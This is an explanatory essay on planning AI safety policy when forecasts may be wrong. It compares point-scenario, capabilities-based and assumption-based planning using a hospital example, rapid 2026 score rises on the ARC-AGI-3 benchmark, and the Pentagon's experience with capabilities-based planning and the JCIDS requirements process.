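# Planning AI safety policy for surprise: forecasts, capabilities and assumptions

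## Three ways to plan when forecasts may be wrong

AI safety policy is the rules, spending and preparations that governments and companies use to try to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns systems that nobody has built yet. Laws take years to write and bring into force, and inspectors and emergency teams take time to hire and train, so policymakers have to commit to plans while experts still disagree about what AI systems will be able to do and when. Military planners, water engineers and public health officials faced this problem long before AI policy existed. Some plan around a forecast, some plan around abilities that would be useful in many different futures, and some examine an existing plan to find the assumptions it depends on.

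### Deep uncertainty and the kinds of surprise

Under deep uncertainty, experts do not know, or cannot agree on, how events will unfold or how likely the outcomes are. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, also includes disagreement about which actions will be available and how much the outcomes matter. His standard example is adaptation to climate change, but he also lists defence and the regulation of new technologies.

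In the standard theory of rational choice, a planner starts with a table. Each row is an action, each column is a way the world might turn out, and each cell holds the consequence of that action in that world. The planner gives every column a probability and every cell a value, multiplies each value by its column's probability, adds up each row, and picks the action with the highest total.

An imaginary hospital must settle its winter plan in September. One plan puts all the extra nurses into January, when forecasters expect influenza to peak. It costs $1 million if they are right and $6 million if the peak comes in December, before the nurses have started. A more flexible plan costs $2 million either way. If p is the probability of a January peak, the January plan has an expected cost of p + 6(1 − p), or 6 − 5p, million dollars, which is less than $2 million only when p is above 0.8. Now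 suppose half the hospital's experts put p at 0.9 and half at 0.6, and no records can show which group is right. The January plan's expected cost is $1.5 million on the first estimate and $3 million on the second, so the experts' estimates support different plans. Under deep uncertainty like this, many analysts would lean towards the flexible plan as a robust option, one that performs acceptably across many different futures, though it may be best in none.

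The table also helps separate three kinds of surprise. An event nobody imagined, such as contamination at the only factory that makes the hospital's intravenous fluid, has no column. An event that people imagined but thought unlikely, such as criminals locking the hospital out of its patient records, has a column with too small a probability. The third kind is an expected event that comes early or late, such as influenza arriving in December.

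Better probabilities would help with the criminals but not with the factory. Decision theorists have proposed rules that need less information, such as choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad, or working with a range of probabilities instead of one. But as Helgeson points out, these rules still need a finished table, so they also miss any event that has no column in it. Bad timing can do as much harm as the other kinds of surprise, even though everybody saw the event coming, if the preparations take longer than the warning lasts.

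### One hospital, planned three ways

A point scenario is one specific, detailed story of the future that a plan is built on. The hospital's managers might assume that influenza will peak in the second week of January and bring sixty extra patients a day, most of them elderly. They then book nurses for those weeks, postpone routine surgery and order the right drugs. Everyone knows what to do and when, the plan costs little, and if the story comes true, no other plan will do better. The best-known example in AI policy is *AI 2027*, a detailed narrative of how AI development might go.

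Planning goes wrong when people forget how uncertain the forecast was. Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, takes the idea of "uncertainty absorption" from the economist Herbert Simon. Staff at the bottom of an organisation know how weak their information is, but the summaries they send upwards leave out their doubts. The hospital's epidemiologist may think the peak could fall anywhere in a ten-week window, while the board reads only "second week of January". Popper describes something similar in the US Department of Defense, where the armed services negotiated an approved set of scenarios at great expense. Nobody then wanted to reopen the agreement, because a new scenario might make some service's favourite programme look useless. Popper advocates planning for robustness and describes these habits more than he measures the harm they do,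 but the mechanism is easy to recognise.

Capabilities-based planning means planning, within a budget, for abilities that are useful across a wide range of possible challenges instead of one or two expected ones. Paul Davis of RAND, an American research organisation, developed a version of it for defence. Our hospital's managers would first list very different winters, such as one with early influenza, one with two viruses at once, one with a month of ice that causes many broken hips, and one with a week without computers. Then they would look for abilities that help in several of them, such as opening forty beds within three days or having nurses trained to work on more than one ward. Their budget is limited, so money spent on cross-training can't be spent on influenza drugs. If the winter goes exactly as forecast, this hospital will do somewhat worse than the one that planned for the point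 scenario.

Assumption-based planning begins later, when a plan already exists. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed this five-step method for the US Army. The hospital's managers would list what must be true for their January plan to work. One assumption might be that nursing homes will accept patients who are ready to leave. If the homes refuse, the beds stay full and the plan fails. This makes the assumption load-bearing, meaning that its failure would force a significant change in the plan. It is also vulnerable, because an outbreak could plausibly close the homes that winter. The managers would therefore watch the number of homes reporting infections (a signpost, or warning sign), pay to vaccinate the homes' staff to help keep the assumption true, and reserve an empty ward in case it fails.

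Both alternatives offer some protection against events that nobody imagined. Forty spare beds are useful whatever brings the patients in. A manager who has written down "intravenous fluid arrives every week" can prepare for a week without it, even if she never imagines that a contaminated factory could stop the supply. But this second method only works for assumptions that somebody writes down, and people seldom list what seems too obvious to mention.

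The approaches also overlap in practice. Planners who want broad capabilities still need scenarios to test them against. Planners who check assumptions need a plan to check, and that plan may well have begun as a point scenario.

Helgeson describes starting from the plan more precisely, using a simplified case from Brown and colleagues (2012) about the reservoirs that supply greater Boston. A planner who starts from the forecast would commission detailed projections of the regional climate and then design reservoirs to suit them. Such projections are expensive and very uncertain, and if the modellers are overconfident, the planner will consider too narrow a range of options.

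Brown and colleagues began instead with the existing reservoirs and a standard that the system should have at least a 95% chance of meeting all demand in any given year. They modelled that chance as a function of average rainfall and temperature, since warmth increases evaporation, and worked backwards to the combinations at which it drops below 95%. This gave them a line on a chart that separates climates that are wet enough from those that are too dry. Climate scientists then have the much easier job of judging only how likely the region is to end up on the dry side.

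Helgeson explains that this simplicity leaves the planner knowing less about how bad failure would be, because "too dry" covers everything from a slight shortfall to a disaster. The line also applies only to the existing reservoirs, so a proposal to enlarge them would need its own line.

### Two meanings of "capability"

Planners use "capability" in two senses, and AI policy and defence planning lean towards different ones. A threat capability is what an adversary or an AI system can do, such as the range of a missile or a model's skill at breaking into computer networks. A response capability is what the planner's own side can do when a challenge comes. For the hospital, how fast a virus spreads is a threat capability, and how many beds staff can open in three days is a response capability.

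AI policy mostly uses "capability" to mean what a threat can do. It typically relies on capability thresholds, levels of AI ability at which a company or law requires stronger safeguards. Defence planning came to emphasise what the defender can do in response, so "capabilities-based planning" in a Pentagon document and "capability-based policy" in an AI company's document may have little in common. A government could measure the abilities of every new model accurately and still have no team ready to act on the results, or it could fund excellent teams but prepare them for the wrong danger. A threshold also depends on a forecast that the safeguards will be ready by the time a model reaches it.

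### A surprise with dates and scores

Results on one test, ARC-AGI-3, show how quickly such forecasts can go wrong. The test is a collection of small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out, and their score depends on how many actions they take compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026 and reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that humans could solve every game, while the most advanced AI models then available scored below 1%. The best of them, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026). Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, were still under 1% when the foundation analysed 160 of their games, as The Decoder reported in *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning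 errors*.

The scores rose sharply in July. ARC Prize's *Results* list 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 9 July and 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. At the start of September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). In November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on that setup and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

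In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. ARC Prize also tests models with an adapter that preserves their hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and with it GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra 100%. The same model can therefore look moderately good or nearly perfect depending on the software around it, which makes it hard to define a threshold by score. The test conditions also changed between March and November. ARC Prize announced a new prompt, in the posts collected as *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, when the best score was 1.5%. But GPT-5.6 still scored below 8% after that change, so the prompt can explain only a small part of the rise in scores.

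The surprise was mainly in the timing. When the test came out, Chollet guessed that a frontier model would need about a year to saturate it, meaning to score so high that the test stops being informative. With the adapter, it took less than six months. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), Chollet said progress had been twice as fast as he predicted and brought forward his forecast for artificial general intelligence.

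ARC Prize had also expected that AI systems would need to explore more than people did, even in games the systems solved. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. This result is closer to an outcome that people had imagined but thought unlikely.

A similar jump had already happened on the original ARC-AGI test. Models took four years, from 2020 to 2024, to climb from 0% to 5%, according to a statement by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024). OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7% in December 2024, a level that a straight line through the two earlier points would not reach until about 2080.

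ARC Prize does not regard GPT-6 Astra as artificial general intelligence, despite its high score. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world, and playing them well does not make a model dangerous. The results matter for planning because of how quickly scores have risen.

If a regulator had responded to the March scores by delaying its rules for AI agents that can navigate unfamiliar systems until 2027, and had planned only for that scenario, it would have been late. A regulator that had invested in response capability might have had a testing team able to examine any new model. One that had written down its assumption about slow progress could have used ARC-AGI-3 as a signpost and seen from the July scores that the assumption was failing. But GPT-6 Astra was released only 55 days after GPT-5.6 scored 7.78%. Very few public bodies can write a rule in that time,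 so the signpost would have been useful only if the regulator had already drafted the rule.

### How to tell whether a planning method works

A good planning method should leave its users with fewer damaging surprises, help them adapt faster when surprises do come, and improve their decisions for the same money. One can measure the speed of adaptation as the time between the event and a change in what the organisation does. Holding spending fixed is essential, because any hospital can protect itself against a bad winter by paying to keep two hundred beds empty all year.

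Evidence on how well these planning methods work is hard to get, partly because a surprise that planners avoided is never observed. If the hospital vaccinates the nursing homes' staff and no outbreak follows, the vaccine may have prevented one, or none may have been coming. Only the cost of the vaccination is certain. A single outcome is also a poor guide to the quality of a decision. In a year when influenza peaks in January, the flexible plan costs a million dollars more than the January plan and looks like a mistake, even if it was the sensible choice in September. Luck would even out over thirty winters, but AI policy doesn't have a comparable record, and the systems it deals with change from one year to the next. Comparing organisations doesn't help either, since those that adopt elaborate planning methods may be the ones with the hardest problems or the most money.

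A method's survival inside an organisation is weak evidence that it works. Popper observes that governments and agencies set up foresight offices with fanfare and then let them decline, and that the offices that last are those that create demand for their work among colleagues. An organisation may keep a popular office whose advice is wrong, or see that nothing has gone wrong and cut the budget of one whose advice is right.

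Researchers can still gather some evidence by comparing what planners wrote before the event with what happened, and by timing the response. They can also give two teams the same problem and budget and let only one use the method, although an exercise leaves out most of the politics. These checks work much better when people commit to predictions in advance, as Chollet did with his guess of a year and ARC Prize did with its expectation about human efficiency. Both predictions turned out wrong, and anyone can see by how much because they were stated beforehand.

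## How capabilities-based planning works

For most of the Cold War, American planners decided how large their forces should be by imagining an enormous war with the Soviet Union. *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (Davis, 2002) called this a trick that had served reasonably well. The Soviets threatened the United States on land, at sea, in the air and in space, so forces built to fight them could usually cope with any other enemy. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the Pentagon lost the enemy it had used to size its forces.

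### The two wars of the 1990s

Les Aspin, President Clinton's first Secretary of Defense, replaced it with two smaller wars: an attack by a rearmed Iraq on Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, and a North Korean invasion of the South. Aspin (1993), in *Report on the Bottom-Up Review*, assumed that each would begin with an armoured attack on a weaker neighbour at short notice, while most American forces were still far away. He estimated that winning one such war would take four or five each of Army divisions, Marine brigades and aircraft carriers with their escorts, plus ten Air Force fighter wings and a hundred heavy bombers. The Gulf War influenced this thinking. In 1992, while still in Congress, Aspin had proposed a unit called the "Desert Storm Equivalent", roughly the force sent to the Gulf in 1991, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Legacy of the Bottom-Up Review*.

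Aspin wanted to be able to win both wars at nearly the same time because a second aggressor might otherwise take advantage of the first war. He also wanted some strength in reserve in case an enemy turned out to be larger than expected.

He described the scenarios as yardsticks and wrote that neither was a prediction. He observed that the United States tends to deter the wars it plans for and to fight the ones it does not anticipate. But the scenarios soon became part of the budget process. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, reported in 1995 that the Pentagon had given the armed services a scenario of the two wars, with force levels and deployment schedules, to use in preparing their programmes and budgets. In Davis's view, planners came to treat the illustrative scenarios as the wars that would actually happen.

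Davis argues that planning for two big wars was less cautious than it may sound, because the scenarios tested some abilities severely but rested on optimistic assumptions about others. A very large enemy army takes time to assemble, so a scenario with one usually includes plenty of warning. Planners might also assume well-stocked bases in the region. A force could pass this test and still lose to a smaller enemy that attacked by surprise. Studies by Davis and his colleagues found that the forces able to fight in the first days affected the outcome more than an extra division did, which the standard scenarios had obscured.

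The size of a war was also hard to predict. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Two at a Time* quotes a RAND finding that peak American deployments in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq were, in critical areas, double what planners had expected.

### From a list of wars to a scenario space

Davis puts the words "under uncertainty" near the start of his definition of capabilities-based planning because he thinks planners too often treat uncertainty as a nuisance. He also includes the budget in the definition, to rule out preparing for every conceivable event. He compares the approach to a family building a house who ask for plenty of electrical sockets, although they don't yet know what they will plug in. The Pentagon adopted the approach in its 2001 Quadrennial Defense Review, a periodic statement of strategy, and set up a new requirements process, JCIDS, in 2003.

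Planners begin by listing possible conflicts, each described in a line or so. Davis lists fifteen, keeping the Iraqi and North Korean invasions and adding, among others, a Chinese attack on Taiwan, a Russian threat to the Baltic states, an American invasion to overthrow a hostile government, and attacks on terrorists in Afghanistan.

Planners then list everything that could vary in each conflict. Davis's categories include how the war begins and who joins it, what each side wants, how large the forces are and how well they fight, the terrain and weather, and technical matters such as how fast an army can move. One combination of these details is a case, and all possible cases make up the scenario space. Planning around a point scenario means treating one case as if it were the whole space.

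The number of possible cases grows very quickly with the number of uncertain details. If ten details of a war are uncertain and planners try only three values for each, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, cases. Nobody could write a story for every one, so analysts run through them with simple computer models.

This exercise can change what planners think they need. Many had assumed that wars in Korea and the Gulf would test American forces thoroughly because they involved different regions and styles of fighting. Davis found that which war it was often mattered less than details such as the amount of warning. Either war would go badly if American forces arrived late or commanders had no working headquarters.

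### Finding what a mission depends on

Davis focuses most of the analysis on missions, such as halting an invasion or destroying mobile missile launchers. The same mission can come up in several wars, and it gives planners something definite to test. Counting tanks and aircraft doesn't show whether a commander could carry out the mission.

In what Davis calls mission-system analysis, planners work out which components a mission needs and then test the whole system in many circumstances. To halt an invasion quickly, for example, commanders need a working headquarters and good information about the enemy. Forces and supplies have to reach the region. Aircraft and missiles have to get past the enemy's air defences and then destroy or delay the advancing army. The mission fails if any of these components fails, but there may be several ways to provide each one. Pilots can deal with air defences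 by attacking them, flying stealth aircraft, or firing from beyond their range. The analysis produces a diagram, which Davis compares to the fault trees that nuclear engineers use to trace how a plant could fail, except that his traces how a mission could succeed.

The next step is exploratory analysis, which means changing many assumptions together and seeing which combinations lead to success. Davis gives an example from a study of wars in the Persian Gulf. The standard was to stop an invading army within 100 km, which is about the depth of Kuwait, using only aircraft and missiles. He shows the results for two values of each of five factors:

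- The army advances at 35 or 70 km a day.
- It stops after losing 1,000 or 3,000 armoured vehicles.
- Its air defences hold off the attackers for one day or five.
- Each attacking aircraft, or its equivalent in missiles, destroys four or eight vehicles a day.
- The defender has 100 or 200 of these aircraft in place on the first day.

That makes 32 combinations, and the defender meets the standard only when most of the conditions are favourable. Davis describes one success in which the army is slow, gives up after losing 1,000 vehicles, and loses the protection of its air defences within a day. Some failures are obvious without a model. Even the slower army covers 175 km in five days, so if its air defences hold for that long, no number of aircraft can stop it within 100 km. A planner who notices this will look for ways to defeat the air defences sooner, or to slow the army by bombing bridges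 and narrow passes, before asking for more aircraft.

The result is a map of the circumstances in which a force would probably succeed, probably fail, or depend on luck and good allies. Davis uses one to argue for a joint strike force that could deploy quickly. In the typical planning scenario, American forces would start moving several days before the war began and would probably succeed without the new force. The new force has an advantage only when American forces start late, so a planner who looked at that scenario alone would see little reason to buy it.

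### Choosing within a budget

After studying missions separately, planners still have to decide which improvements to buy. Davis suggests a scorecard on which they mark each candidate out of ten for its usefulness in two classes of war, for managing the forces, and for reassuring allies and deterring enemies. They multiply each mark by the weight given to its category, add up the results and compare the total with the candidate's cost.

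In Davis's illustration, which uses invented figures, a package of small guided bombs scores 6.2 and costs $50 million, while a large package of communications and surveillance equipment scores 7.0 but costs $2 billion. The bombs rank first because they give far more improvement per dollar. Davis divides the whole score by the cost, even though the existing force already scores 5.0. Dividing only the gain above 5.0 would be more accurate, but with his figures the ranking is the same.

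The weights are a matter of opinion, as Davis acknowledges. He recommends repeating the exercise from about three points of view, such as those of someone who cares most about being ready next year, someone who wants to replace ageing equipment, and someone who would accept smaller forces in return for new technology. If a purchase ranks high from every point of view, it would be embarrassing not to fund it. He says such purchases, including large orders of guided munitions and spare parts for transport aircraft, had been neglected because they seemed dull or because no single part of the organisation had a strong reason to fight for them.

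### A worked example

An imaginary country has promised to defend an ally and may also have to protect civilians in a civil war elsewhere. It has $10 billion to spend and three options. All the figures here are invented.

The armoured force travels by sea and costs $10 billion. The air force flies from the ally's airfields and costs $9 billion. The mixed force, which also costs $10 billion, consists of a brigade stationed near the ally, missiles on ships, and a permanently staffed headquarters. The minimum standard is to stop the enemy within 100 km of the border in an invasion, and to have troops protecting the main city within ten days in the civil war.

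| Case | Armoured force | Air force | Mixed force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected invasion, with ten days' warning | 30 km: pass | 50 km: pass | 80 km: pass |
| Invasion with two days' warning | 220 km: fail | 90 km: pass | 90 km: pass |
| Invasion after missiles close the ally's ports and airfields | 180 km: fail | 250 km: fail | 90 km: pass |
| Invasion in which the ally's army collapses | 80 km: pass | 140 km: fail | 150 km: fail |
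| Civil war | 25 days: fail | No troops: fail | 8 days: pass |
| Standards met | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Planners who studied only the expected invasion would buy the armoured force, which stops the enemy after 30 km. The mixed force does worst in that case, stopping the enemy after 80 km, but that is still good enough. It also meets the standard in three of the other four cases, which makes it the most robust of the three options. It would fail if the ally's army collapsed. Buying the armoured force as well would cover that danger, but the two together would cost twice the budget.

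The answer depends on which cases the planners include. Suppose they leave out the civil war because a neighbour has agreed to deal with it, and the missile attack because they think it far-fetched. Each option then passes two of the three remaining cases. If someone now splits the collapse of the ally's army into two cases, one where the soldiers desert and one where they run out of fuel, and the distances stay the same, the armoured force wins by three to two because the same danger is counted twice.

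This gives people a reason to argue about the list. *A Guide to Capability-Based Planning (CBP)*, a handbook for defence ministries by Taliaferro, Gonzalez and colleagues (2019), warns that groups with a favourite piece of equipment will promote scenarios that require it. In our example, the generals who command the tanks would argue about the ally's army.

Weights can change the result even if everybody accepts the original five cases. Suppose the planners give half the weight to the collapse of the ally's army, 20% to the expected invasion, and 10% to each of the other three cases. The armoured force now meets standards that carry 70% of the weight, compared with 50% for the mixed force.

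They might also care how far the enemy advances, not only whether it passes the 100 km line. If we leave the civil war aside, give the expected invasion a weight of w, and divide the remaining weight equally among the other three invasions, the enemy advances an average of 30w + 160(1 − w) km against the armoured force and 80w + 110(1 − w) km against the mixed force. These averages are equal when w is 0.5, so they should choose the armoured force if they put more than half the weight on the expected invasion, and the mixed force if they put less.

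If planners weight each case by its probability, the weights depend partly on the choice they are supposed to guide. Davis argues that a war may be unlikely only because the United States is ready to fight it, so planners who cut the forces for unlikely wars could make those wars more likely. Similarly, if the imaginary country buys an armoured force that takes more than a week to arrive, its enemy has a good reason to attack with two days' warning.

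### Why scenarios remain

Capabilities-based planners still study threats, so Davis calls the common contrast with "threat-based planning" a red herring. The Pentagon was then spending nearly $400 billion a year, and he pointed out that nobody seriously proposed spending it on insurance against the abstract possibility of some threat. He objected to relying on one or two detailed scenarios. In *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005), the National Research Council agrees that the older analysis went wrong mainly because it used such point scenarios, and that planners should still consider a range of specific threats.

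The worked example had to start with an enemy, an ally and a border. Davis also thinks people worry more creatively about a war that seems real, and that concrete stories reveal needs a general description would miss. For example, a helicopter designer who has read scenarios set in deserts is more likely to remember that dust wears away the blades. Planners therefore keep scenarios as tests, but they need many of them and have to vary the details in each one.

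*Bad Idea*, a 2017 essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, is the most direct attack on the supposed contrast. It describes the argument over capabilities and threats as largely false, because both approaches assess threats and differ only in how many they examine. The essay notes that neither of the two wars planned for in the 1990s, a second Iraqi invasion of its neighbours and a North Korean invasion of the South, had taken place. Instead, the United States had invaded Iraq, and American forces had fought insurgents and scattered irregular groups that neither scenario included.

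This is good evidence that two scenarios were too few, but it doesn't show that Davis's method would have produced better forces. American preparations may also have helped to deter a North Korean invasion, in which case planning for it was useful even though it never happened. Aspin had made the same point about deterrence in 1993.

CSIS would prefer people to argue about how to divide money between gaps they can already see and dangers that may appear later. The answer depends on how sure they are. Taliaferro and colleagues say that planning around a few threats is useful when those threats are easy to recognise and one or a few scenarios can describe them. CSIS warns that even then, planners should test their forces against other possibilities, because enemies adapt. The essay defends the idea behind "capabilities-based planning" but concludes that the phrase has caused too much confusion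 to be worth saving.

### What the method costs

Considering more cases takes more work, and some of it needs people and tools an organisation may not have. The National Research Council doubted that analysts could cover the scenario space with large, complex models, and recommended simple models for most of the work and detailed ones in a few places. But a simple model can leave out something important, and Davis admits that at worst such models are simplistic. He wants analysts to check them against detailed simulations, war games and real experience, all of which takes time.

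When the head of the Canadian Forces ordered the adoption of capabilities-based planning in 2005, Canada found that it needed new tools. Blakeney, Billyard and colleagues describe three that analysts developed, including one for comparing the value of very different capabilities and another for estimating costs. Poorer or less experienced ministries may need more preparation. Taliaferro and colleagues list nine things a country needs before it begins, including agreed scenarios, a trained planning staff and a senior leader with the authority to overrule the separate services. They call this preparatory stage "year zero" and warn that it can last a long time.

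It is also hard to know when to stop. With a point scenario, planners can stop once their forces can win the chosen war, but in a scenario space somebody can always propose a stronger enemy or a shorter warning. Taliaferro and colleagues observe that no one can plan for everything, so political leaders have to say which risks they will accept. In Davis's example, the Pentagon decided that it needed to be able to drop a brigade of parachute troops but not a division, because it could think of few uses for the larger operation and keeping the troops ready would cost a great deal. That was a judgement about value, and he doubts that any rigorous method could replace it.

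Assets that serve several missions are hard to account for. If each service scores purchases only by its own missions, it may undervalue transport aircraft or a shared headquarters, since most of the benefit goes to others. If planners credit the asset in full to every mission, they may count on it in two places at once. Taliaferro and colleagues illustrate this with a sample disaster relief plan in which one unit must both do construction work and run an airfield. The plan works if the unit can do one job after the other, but not if both are urgent on the first day and it has too few people to do them together.

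The two-war plan had the same weakness. Aspin expected some scarce aircraft, including B-2 bombers and F-117 stealth aircraft, to fight in the first war and then move to the second. Large peacekeeping operations would draw on the same forces, so he accepted that the United States could not carry one out while fighting both wars. But GAO's *Bottom-Up Review* found that the Pentagon had not fully analysed whether forces could move from other operations to a war, or from one war to the next, or whether there would be enough transport for them.

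## How capabilities-based planning performed at the Pentagon

The Pentagon published its 2001 Quadrennial Defense Review on 30 September, less than three weeks after the attacks on New York and Washington. Over the next few years, officials rebuilt much of the department's planning around capabilities-based planning. Their main creation was the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), which ran from 2003 until the department ordered its abolition in 2025. The trial was long, but it covered only part of what Davis had proposed.

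### One word, two meanings

The review's main argument was that planners should think more about how an enemy might fight than about who the enemy would be or where the war would happen. Its reasoning was that the United States could anticipate how an enemy might fight, but could not know which countries or groups would threaten it decades later. Michael Pietrucha, an Air Force colonel, quoted this argument when he attacked the approach in USNI News in 2015.

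In that argument, "capability" meant threat capability. But planners were also told in the same passage to identify the capabilities that American forces would need, which are response capabilities.

In the summer of 2004, Pentagon officials defined "capability" in a 24-word sentence about effects, standards, conditions, means, ways and tasks. The definition was broad enough to cover the capture of a hill, the manoeuvre used to capture it and the infantry company that carries out the manoeuvre. In early 2007 the Pentagon still had no official definition of capabilities-based planning, although most of its organisations were doing something under that name.

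Some of this work was useful. Civilian officials and the Joint Staff, which serves the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, began building a shared collection of scenarios and data. They hoped the services would then argue about what the results meant, instead of each choosing scenarios that suited it. This was a step towards the wide range of cases that Davis wanted.

Control of the money changed much less. The President and the Secretary of Defense set strategy, and combatant commanders, the senior officers responsible for regions such as the Pacific or the Middle East, run operations. But the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps write the budgets and employ most of the analysts. The Aldridge study, a January 2004 review of Pentagon decision-making, found that this division of labour made it harder to plan for the force as a whole. The department revised its budget process based on the study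 but left the services in control of most of the money.

That arrangement makes sense in that naval officers know more about ships than a central staff does, and competition between services can produce better ideas. But only the Secretary could settle a dispute between services over money, and no Secretary has time for more than a few. Joint Staff officers were poorly placed to help because their promotions depended on their own services. The services' shares of the defence budget had stayed steady for decades, even as the dangers changed greatly, which suggests that changes in planning had seldom moved much money between them.

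### How a proposal moved through JCIDS

Defense Secretary Rumsfeld complained in 2002 that the old requirements system required the wrong things and left out the right ones, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008). Under that system, each service proposed weapons that suited its own vision of war. Some duplicated other services' weapons, and some could not exchange information with them.

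JCIDS was supposed to start from missions. A sponsor, usually one of the services, compared what forces could do with what they needed to do. It described any gap in an "initial capabilities document" and suggested ways to fill it, which could include new training or organisation as well as equipment. A Joint Staff official known as the gatekeeper decided who should review the document, and the sponsor answered comments from specialist boards and other interested offices. The most important proposals then went to the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a committee of senior officers from all the services, chaired by the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

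If the council agreed that the gap was real, the sponsor compared possible solutions and chose one. The sponsor then wrote a second document, the "capability development document", which set out how well the new system had to perform. This went through similar reviews. A third document followed before production began.

This sequence follows Davis's logic, since planners establish what a mission lacks before they choose equipment. But the council's approval did not provide funding, and the process did not require anyone to compare one gap with another.

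### What the auditors found

GAO examined the proposals that were important enough to go to the council between July 2003 and May 2008. The services had sponsored 60 of the 90 initial documents, while the combatant commands, which would have to use the results in combat, had sponsored 12.

GAO also followed 203 proposals of both main types. The council had approved all 140 that completed the process. Another 57 were still under review, and sponsors had let the remaining six lapse. Reviewers did send weak proposals back for more work, so approval was not automatic. But officials told GAO that they did not rank proposals across different missions. Because the process also eventually approved nearly every proposal, it left the difficult choices among them to others.

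JCIDS had no equivalent of Davis's scorecard. It worked as if the managers of our imaginary hospital had agreed that every ward's request met a real need and then let each ward decide what to buy.

The Pentagon had more programmes than it could pay for even before JCIDS began. In fiscal year 2000, completing its major weapons would have cost about four times the money available each year for developing and buying equipment. By 2007 the ratio had risen to 5.8. JCIDS can explain only a little of this increase, because GAO's yearly figures show the largest jump, from 3.3 to 5.2, between 2002 and 2003, before the new process had begun to operate. The ratio then rose more slowly, but JCIDS did not bring it down.

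Most of the boards that were supposed to take the wider view had twelve staff or fewer, while Army and Air Force officials said their services had several hundred people working on capabilities. The analysis behind one proposal could cost several million dollars and take several years of staff time, so the boards mainly commented on what the services sent them. Officials at several combatant commands said they had to find a service that shared a need in order to get it met.

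Sponsors sometimes skipped the analysis altogether. In 2008, GAO reviewed 19 proposals for intelligence and surveillance equipment and found that 12 sponsors had not completed the assessments that Pentagon policy required.

The process did occasionally work as its designers had hoped. When the Navy asked for a precision landing system for its aircraft carriers, the reviewing board noticed that the Air Force had a similar need and covered both with one proposal. But in another case GAO described, the Army gave the company already making the Air Force's Predator drone a separate contract to develop a similar drone, the Warrior, and the two services later struggled to agree on common requirements.

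The main complaints had not changed by 2011. Of two GAO reports that year, *DOD Weapon Systems* found that the council still did not rank requirements or look for overlaps between proposed programmes. *Defense Management* reported that the combatant commands questioned the value of a process whose decisions were only advice to the people who wrote the budgets.

### How long approval took

Congress was more worried about delay. It passed a law that took many proposals away from the council, and from November 2018 the council reviewed only requirements that affected more than one service. In *Weapon System Requirements* (2021), GAO tried to find out whether the change had made approval faster, but couldn't because the Joint Staff's records were too poor.

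The Joint Staff's guidance called for reviews to take no more than 103 days, a figure with no analysis behind it. GAO picked 12 development documents as examples, and none completed review within that time. The Army had withdrawn one of them from the process, yet the Joint Staff's database showed it as approved after about 800 days. The data table in GAO's *Weapon System Requirements* compares the Joint Staff's figures for the other eleven with those of the services. One document took 143 days by the service's count and 1,354 by the Joint Staff's. Officials explained that if anyone opened an approved document, the software replaced the approval date with the date it was opened.

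Probably the most influential number in the debate comes from the same database. Mansouri, McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Report on Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System*, used the database to model how long a sponsor needed to get both main documents approved, one after the other. They warned that they had data on only 20 documents, all from the Navy, and that they could not tell whether the slow ones were more complicated because the contents were classified. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center (2024), which had published their study, reported that the development document alone took an average of 336 days in the same sample. Special Operations Command had developed its own faster process.

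In February 2025, *Required to Fail*, by Dan Patt and Bill Greenwalt, put the time needed to validate requirements at more than 800 days, a figure probably taken from the 2022 model. Patt is a fellow of the Hudson Institute, a conservative research organisation, and Greenwalt is a former Pentagon official responsible for industrial policy. They were campaigning to abolish JCIDS without further study, and described it as a "ceremonial priesthood". Patt made the same case in a shorter opinion piece, *Pentagon's Joint Requirements Process Must Go*.

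| Source | What the figure covers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2008 | First document, approved proposals | 319 days |
| GAO, 2008 | Development document, approved proposals | 242 days |
| GAO, 2021 | Eleven development documents, services' records | 216 days |
| GAO, 2021 | The same eleven, Joint Staff database | 498 days |
| Mansouri and colleagues, 2022 | Both documents in succession, modelled | 852 days |
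| Patt and Greenwalt, 2025 | "Validating requirements" | More than 800 days |

If the fault GAO found also affected the Navy's records, the real average may be well below 852 days. But the process was slow even by GAO's two averages from 2008, which add up to 561 days, and a sponsor could spend a year or more on analysis before submitting anything.

Some of the delay came from the services. In one Air Force programme, a funding dispute among the service's own managers added more than six months to a step that should have taken two weeks. Sponsors told GAO that reviewers' comments had improved their documents. GAO allowed that a long review may be reasonable for a large and expensive weapon, but it is much harder to justify for something that troops need during a war.

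### Iraq and Afghanistan

American forces were fighting in Afghanistan within weeks of the 2001 review and invaded Iraq in March 2003, the year JCIDS began. New weapons take many years to develop, so the troops' initial equipment came almost entirely from earlier planning. The first years of these wars therefore provide little evidence of whether capabilities-based planning produces better forces, but they do show how quickly the new process could respond when the wars didn't go as planners expected.

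It responded badly. Units in both countries needed better satellite communications, so the Army went outside the normal processes for requirements, buying and budgeting to get a $2 billion network based on commercial technology. GAO agreed that the network helped the troops but pointed out that the Army had avoided the usual oversight for a programme of that size.

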